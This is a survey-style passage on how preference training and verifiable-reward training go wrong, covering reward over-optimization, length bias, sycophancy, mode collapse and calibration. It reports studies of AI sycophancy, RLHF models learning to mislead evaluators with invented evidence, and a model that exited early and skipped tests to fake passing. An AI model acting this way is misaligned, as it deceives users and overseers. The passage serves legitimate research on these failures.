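reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

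| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, and its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so strengthening the penalty had the same effect on the score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

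Random noise in the scores explains only part of the curve. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, and the rest is noise. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't make the true quality fall, so the fall must have another cause, such as the policy finding answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

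The gold judge in this experiment was a model trained on labels that people had made in a hurry. The curves therefore show how far a reward model diverges from its labels, but not how accurate those labels are.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

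σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once K passes roughly log M. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases √(log M) by only 41%.

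They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely and clearly wasn't proportional to M or √M. But log M fitted almost as well, and it fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show whether the rule also holds when a policy is trained.

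### The same curve without a reward model

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. SLiC is a related loss that stops increasing the margin once it reaches a fixed target. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

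As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. With weak penalties, win rates peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. IPO over-optimized less than the other two losses, and the largest model trained with IPO hardly over-optimized at all.

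Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the training objective constrains the policy, since the loss doesn't control the probability of answers outside the dataset (see the section on DPO). Developers also can't tell when to stop training from the usual statistics. A DPO model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had almost no relation to its win rate, so a developer has to generate answers at several points in training and have someone judge them.

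### Collapse in repeated rounds

Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new answers from the policy gives labelers a chance to correct the errors that the policy exploits. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can also fail. The policy's answers become training data for the next reward model, but standard training treats the current reward model as fixed. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers then dominate the new training data. In their analysis, retraining on such data can reinforce the errors instead of removing them, a result they call alignment collapse.

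In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. A larger reward model substantially improved ordinary repeated RLHF, so fixing the problem doesn't always require a new algorithm.

Their fix, foresighted policy optimization, adds a term for the policy's influence on the next reward model. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a language model. A simpler version, for a reward model that learns to predict quality directly, is

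corrected reward = r(y) − γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · g(y)

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, U(y) is its true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and g(y) measures how strongly retraining on the answer would change its score. Suppose an answer scores 3 but has a true quality of 1. With γ = 1 and g = 0.5, its corrected reward is 2. An answer that scores 2.2 and deserves it keeps its 2.2 and now wins.

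In practice nobody knows U(y). Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the error from the reward model's last two versions. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 3.0 to 2.6, the old score was probably too high, and the new one will probably fall further.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 500 rounds, with another 1-billion-parameter model standing in for the human labelers. A larger model then compared the trained models' answers to TruthfulQA questions. The version that consulted the simulated labelers for its correction won 63.2% of its comparisons with standard training, excluding ties. Part of its lead may come from having information that standard training lacked when choosing answers. The practical version won 242 comparisons and lost 201, a 54.6% win rate, with 374 ties. This advantage is small and reflects an AI judge's preferences rather than a count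 of true answers.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overrate. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They sorted the answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, so that a large change in length could not explain an improvement.

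| | WebGPT questions | StackExchange questions | RLCD dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People | Votes on posts | Automatic |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over SFT: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

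On the WebGPT questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. StackExchange answers were already near the length limit, so lengthening them could add less reward.

The last row comes from a second experiment, which rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges rated the resulting models about as highly as models trained with a real reward model. The judges may also prefer longer answers, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the length-only model had a win rate of 56% with an average of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 48% with an average of 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

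Several methods were tried to stop answers from growing longer, including a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty on length. The answers were shorter than with ordinary PPO but still longer than the SFT model's, and they always earned a lower reward than with ordinary PPO. Balancing the training pairs by length, so that length no longer indicated which answer people preferred, lowered the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

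A longer answer can be better because it can contain more information, but a policy can also lengthen its answers without gaining knowledge. The length-normalized losses described earlier address one source of this problem in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a length penalty to DPO changed the curve but didn't prevent over-optimization.

Evaluation can correct for length as well. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a chat test with an AI judge. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this version fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, using the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then predicts the win rate if the length difference were zero. Suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from length. The raw win rate is σ(0.6) = 65%, and the length-controlled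 one is σ(0.2) = 55%.

This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, but it doesn't completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write shorter or longer answers.

### Agreement with the user

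Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. In another test, which used questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA, MATH and other datasets, the user replied to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also judged solutions to MATH problems more favorably when the user claimed to like them or to have written them.

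To test whether preference data reward this behavior, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

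They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable on harder misconceptions. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

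Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, but Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when optimization makes sycophancy worse. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief and divide the starting model's answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Training to the optimum increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones, where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

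Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers then choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, and the rate rises to 40%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 65%. A bias that is hard to detect in the labels can therefore have a large effect on the policy. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, the rate stays at zero.

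The average is sensitive to extreme scores, so a few sycophantic answers that score extremely well can reduce the advantage of corrections, even if corrections usually score higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

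OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it said that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and trusted the positive results. If a thumbs-up measures whether a user enjoyed a reply, a trial of whether users like the model will tend to miss sycophancy too.

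Shapira and colleagues consider OpenAI's explanation consistent with their theory. But OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each change, so the explanation still relies on the company's own judgment.

### Measurements from 2026

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, but many earlier measurements didn't separate this kind of agreement from sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model classify each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then measured how far each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more.

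| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and they often did so when agreement was justified. The exceptions varied by dataset. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap between the first and last columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries.

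These results weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery. Preference data could still lead models to flatter users, because Shapira and colleagues' analysis shows that strong optimization can turn a small bias into a large one.

AI judges can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points.

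Placing a profile of the user just before the question had the largest effect and required no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Sycophancy may therefore return when a product starts storing information about its users, even if the developer has fixed the preference data.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question in this study had two options, and the model picked one and argued for it. In APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

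"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes experiments that trained Llama 2 7B on QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on APPS, first with SFT and then with PPO. One QuALITY model learned from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments for answers, and another from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests.

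The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgements.

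| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The last row compares the models' answers only on questions that both got wrong. The evaluators tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs.

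The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the QuALITY model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence included convincing statistics. The programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but the evaluators' tests found errors only in the earlier one.

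Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the QuALITY model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. On a random 160 of the questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training with the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY they were often unsure, because the reward had not encouraged the model to explain its choice well. This control suggests that the models became misleading because of the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

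The study covers only two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. The evaluators had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could check only parts of it. The programming reward also came from a rule rather than from human judgements. The rule rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and Wen and colleagues chose it because the evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The model was therefore trained on nearly the same check that it later had to pass. The rule's results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another, at 0.63.

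### Remedies for the reward model

A reward model can misjudge what people want, so developers can train several and compare their scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and another answer 3.9, 0.4 and 2.0. The second answer has the higher average, 2.1 against 2.0, but the disagreement suggests that at least one model is wrong about it. Ranking the answers by their lowest scores favors the first, 1.9 against 0.4.

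Using several reward models works only when they make different mistakes. If all of them overrate long answers, they will agree on the wrong one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring. Chen and colleagues instead use one model and a pessimistic term that lowers the estimated reward of answers poorly represented in the data. In their version of DPO, this becomes an imitation term similar to those that protect chosen answers from displacement. They also estimate a possible labelling error for each pair, so that a few wrong labels have less influence.

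Other corrections target sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Best-of-n sampling with this modified input gave less sycophantic answers, but a perfect judge would still have done much better. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs.

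### Help for the evaluators

A better reward model can't fix wrong labels. If people approve a faulty program, a reward model that predicts their judgement perfectly will give it a high score. To catch such faults, the people labelling answers need more time, better tools or help from another model.

A model-written critique points out possible faults for a person to check. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model trained to criticize code found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer such bugs than the critic did alone. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2024 on QuALITY questions, with judges who couldn't see the passage. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

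Wen and colleagues caution that most research on such help hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Checked rewards and their exploits

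RLVR avoids the errors of labelers and reward models, but the policy still optimizes whatever the automatic check measures. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward was such a check, and the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. Requiring programs to pass all the tests, an average of 34 per problem, largely prevented this in their control experiment.

More tests don't help if a model can avoid running them. In March 2025, OpenAI described a model that learned to do this while training on programming tasks. It learned to end the program early, so that the test software recorded a success, and to make the software skip tests.

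Such faults are usually easier to repair than faults in preference labels. A developer who finds that an incorrect program received full reward knows that the check is faulty and can add a test or block the trick. But Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model that favors a flattering answer may be accurately reproducing its labelers' preferences.

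## Less varied answers and unreliable confidence

Preference training also changes how a model spreads probability over possible answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun about a coffee that "got mugged". Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse". It matters for mathematics and code because repeated attempts at a problem help little if they are all alike. Concentrating probability on fewer answers can also make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies.

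### Why training concentrates probability

At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training. But if one answer's reward is 0.5 higher and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e⁵, or about 148. So small errors in a reward model can remove most of the variety among answers that people would find equally good.

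Labelers' tastes add to this effect. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that a pretrained model finds likely:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The answer that was likelier under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other.

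Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With no bias, training leaves these probabilities unchanged. If α equals β, then γ = 2 and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ = 5, the first answer's probability rises to 97%.

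The estimates of α are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. They use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so they can't be plugged directly into it. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful.

Replacing people with AI judges probably won't remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge.

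A different prompt can recover some of the variety. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts the model for five answers and their probabilities, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when it was asked for one answer at a time. Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 when the model was asked for one at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for a list of five, and 3.01 when the list included probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as asking for all the answers.

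The prompt also helped with mathematics data. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before SFT and 26.1% after SFT on 1,000 problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time. It averaged 30.5% after SFT on problems from a plain list and 32.7% after SFT on problems from a list with probabilities.

### Generalization and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF (using PPO) on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They trained some models to summarize Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. They trained others to follow instructions and also tested them on new instructions with several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers. RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data.

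The researchers also sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and logic. To measure differences in meaning, they converted each answer into a list of numbers and subtracted the average similarity between the lists from one. The RLHF models' answers to the same input varied substantially less than the SFT models' did. On some measures, the RLHF models' answers to different inputs were also more alike.

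In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the summarization test with newer models and more methods. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Reddit data, to reference summaries. PPO and GRPO used a learned reward model.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
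|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, but DPO scored much higher on Reddit. Its win rate was therefore 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, compared with 3.8 points for GRPO. The researchers describe DPO as over-specialized because of this gap, though it still beat SFT on news by 22 points. DPO did reduce the diversity of meaning, from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24. ORPO's figure was 0.32.

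The most uniform summaries came from training on synthetic news preferences. The chosen answer was always a larger model's summary, and the rejected one was the dataset's original summary. This raised DPO's win rate on news to 78.5%, but diversity fell to 0.07–0.08 for DPO and the other offline methods, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the reference summaries. The AI judge evaluated one summary at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

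### Which stage removes the variety

The Allen Institute released a checkpoint of OLMo 3 after every training stage, so researchers can see at which stages the models lose diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. The table shows how each stage changed the diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

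| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | | | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of variety came before preference training. Its SFT data consisted of reasoning traces from only two teacher models. The Instruct model's SFT data had more sources and left more variety for DPO to remove. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

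*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis of other models in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions each got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary more than the data they are supposed to match, so a loss of diversity isn't inevitable.

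Some of the lost variety is among wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct ones. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss also appeared among correct answers. The share was 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, so most of the variety lost in code was among wrong answers.

Variety among correct solutions affects how much a model gains from majority voting, which samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer. On algebra problems from MATH, RL-Zero and the Think model with its reasoning turned off both scored about 49%. RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Voting lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA because the most common answer was often a misconception.

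### Repeated attempts at mathematics and code

The first section compared two models with the same pass@1, one that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves the same half of the problems. A user who can make ten attempts and check them, for example with a good set of tests, would much prefer the first model.

The first model is also easier to improve with GRPO. When it samples eight answers to a problem, they include both right and wrong ones 99% of the time. The second model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, so they give GRPO no training signal. *PRISM* (2026) describes this problem in practice, with reinforcement learning stalling once the sampled solutions become variants of one another. For proofs, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) likewise notes that extra samples help only if they follow different lines of reasoning.

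On HumanEval, OLMo 3 Think solves more problems than OLMo 3 Instruct on the first try (87.7% against 81.2%), but fewer when each model gets 16 tries (pass@16, 95.7% against 98.2%). The second gap is only about four problems.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar reversal within one model's training. They sampled 512 answers per problem from Tülu 3.1 8B on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model had been through SFT and DPO before RLVR. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, it did better than before RLVR at pass@16 but worse at pass@256.

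Lucky guesses can inflate scores at such a large k. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing the right number without a valid solution, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. A model that answers more randomly can therefore look more capable than it is. Guessing matters less in code, where a program has to pass many tests.

### Whether RLVR adds ability

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported that pretrained models overtook their RLVR-trained versions when both had enough tries. On this view, RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and makes it lose some rare ones. Later that year, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve some puzzles that its starting model failed to solve at every number of tries tested.

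Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. All the OLMo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested scored 94% to 97% on GSM8K at pass@16, including the pretrained one, which got only 56% on the first try. This suggests that later training mainly made the models more reliable. But the pretrained model nearly solves GSM8K with 16 tries, so the test can't show much about new abilities. RLVR slightly increased the diversity of the Think model's answers, so it doesn't always make answers less varied.

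Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made some stored facts easier to recall, but their experiments don't clearly support either side. The researchers deliberately measured reliable recall rather than pass@k, so the results don't show whether the original model would have found the facts with hundreds of tries.

In long problems, better reliability and new ability are hard to tell apart. If a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries. Raising the success rate of each step to 95% lifts the overall rate to about 60%. The model can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before, even though none of the steps is new to it. If the original model's overall success rate had been one in a million, it would almost certainly have failed on all of 256 tries.

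### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and exactly calibrated in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group, which here is 10 points.

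The best-known example of post-training worsening calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.7 points before post-training to 7.4 points afterwards. OpenAI didn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same pattern more generally, saying that RLHF skews probabilities towards answers that were already likely.

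The sharpening formula shows how a calibrated model can become overconfident. Suppose the model gives one answer 70% and the other 30% on each of a set of two-option questions. With γ = 2, these probabilities become 84% and 16%. The model still picks the same answers and is right 70% of the time, but its confidence is now 14 points too high.

If sharpening were the only cause, dividing every log-probability by γ would undo it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that a simple adjustment of this kind made an RLHF model fairly well calibrated. Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers can also help. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of several RLHF models was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities.

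Preference training can distort stated confidence too. Leng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether or not the answers were good. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in the same year that human preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. A policy trained with such reward models can raise its score by sounding more certain.

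### Rewarding stated doubt

Ordinary RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as a justified answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence q after its answer, and rewards it with

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming 100% confidence earns an average of 0.40, while stating 70% earns 0.49, the highest possible. In general, stating the true chance p earns p², so the model also gains by becoming more accurate. In the experiments, this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary RLVR made calibration worse. Li and colleagues, who developed the comparison training described in the section on mathematics, object that the extra text takes time and may leave the user with a warning that they can't act on.

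A model can also abstain, or decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Its accuracy on the questions it answers should then rise, but the share of all questions it gets right may fall, because it gives up some lucky guesses.

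Li and colleagues measured abstention on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. The F1 score combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Abstention F1, with instruction to abstain | Abstention F1, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
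| OLMo 3 32B: SFT | 68.9 | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B: DPO | 70.3 | 67.8 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B: comparison training | 69.1 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-14B: pretrained | 46.6 | 70.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B: SFT, then RLVR | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.8 |

DPO made the OLMo model slightly better at mathematics and slightly worse at abstaining. The Qwen results only partly support the researchers' claim that standard training makes models abstain less. When the prompt told the Qwen model to abstain if necessary, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 59.5% before training to 49.9% after. Without that instruction, the rate rose from 38.7% to 45.2%.

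Adding the comparison stage before SFT and RLVR raised the 14B model's abstention F1 by 5.6 points, on top of the small gain in mathematics described earlier. The researchers also rewarded abstention directly in an extra round of reinforcement learning. This left the 14B model's mathematics score roughly unchanged, but it improved abstention mainly when the model was prompted to abstain.
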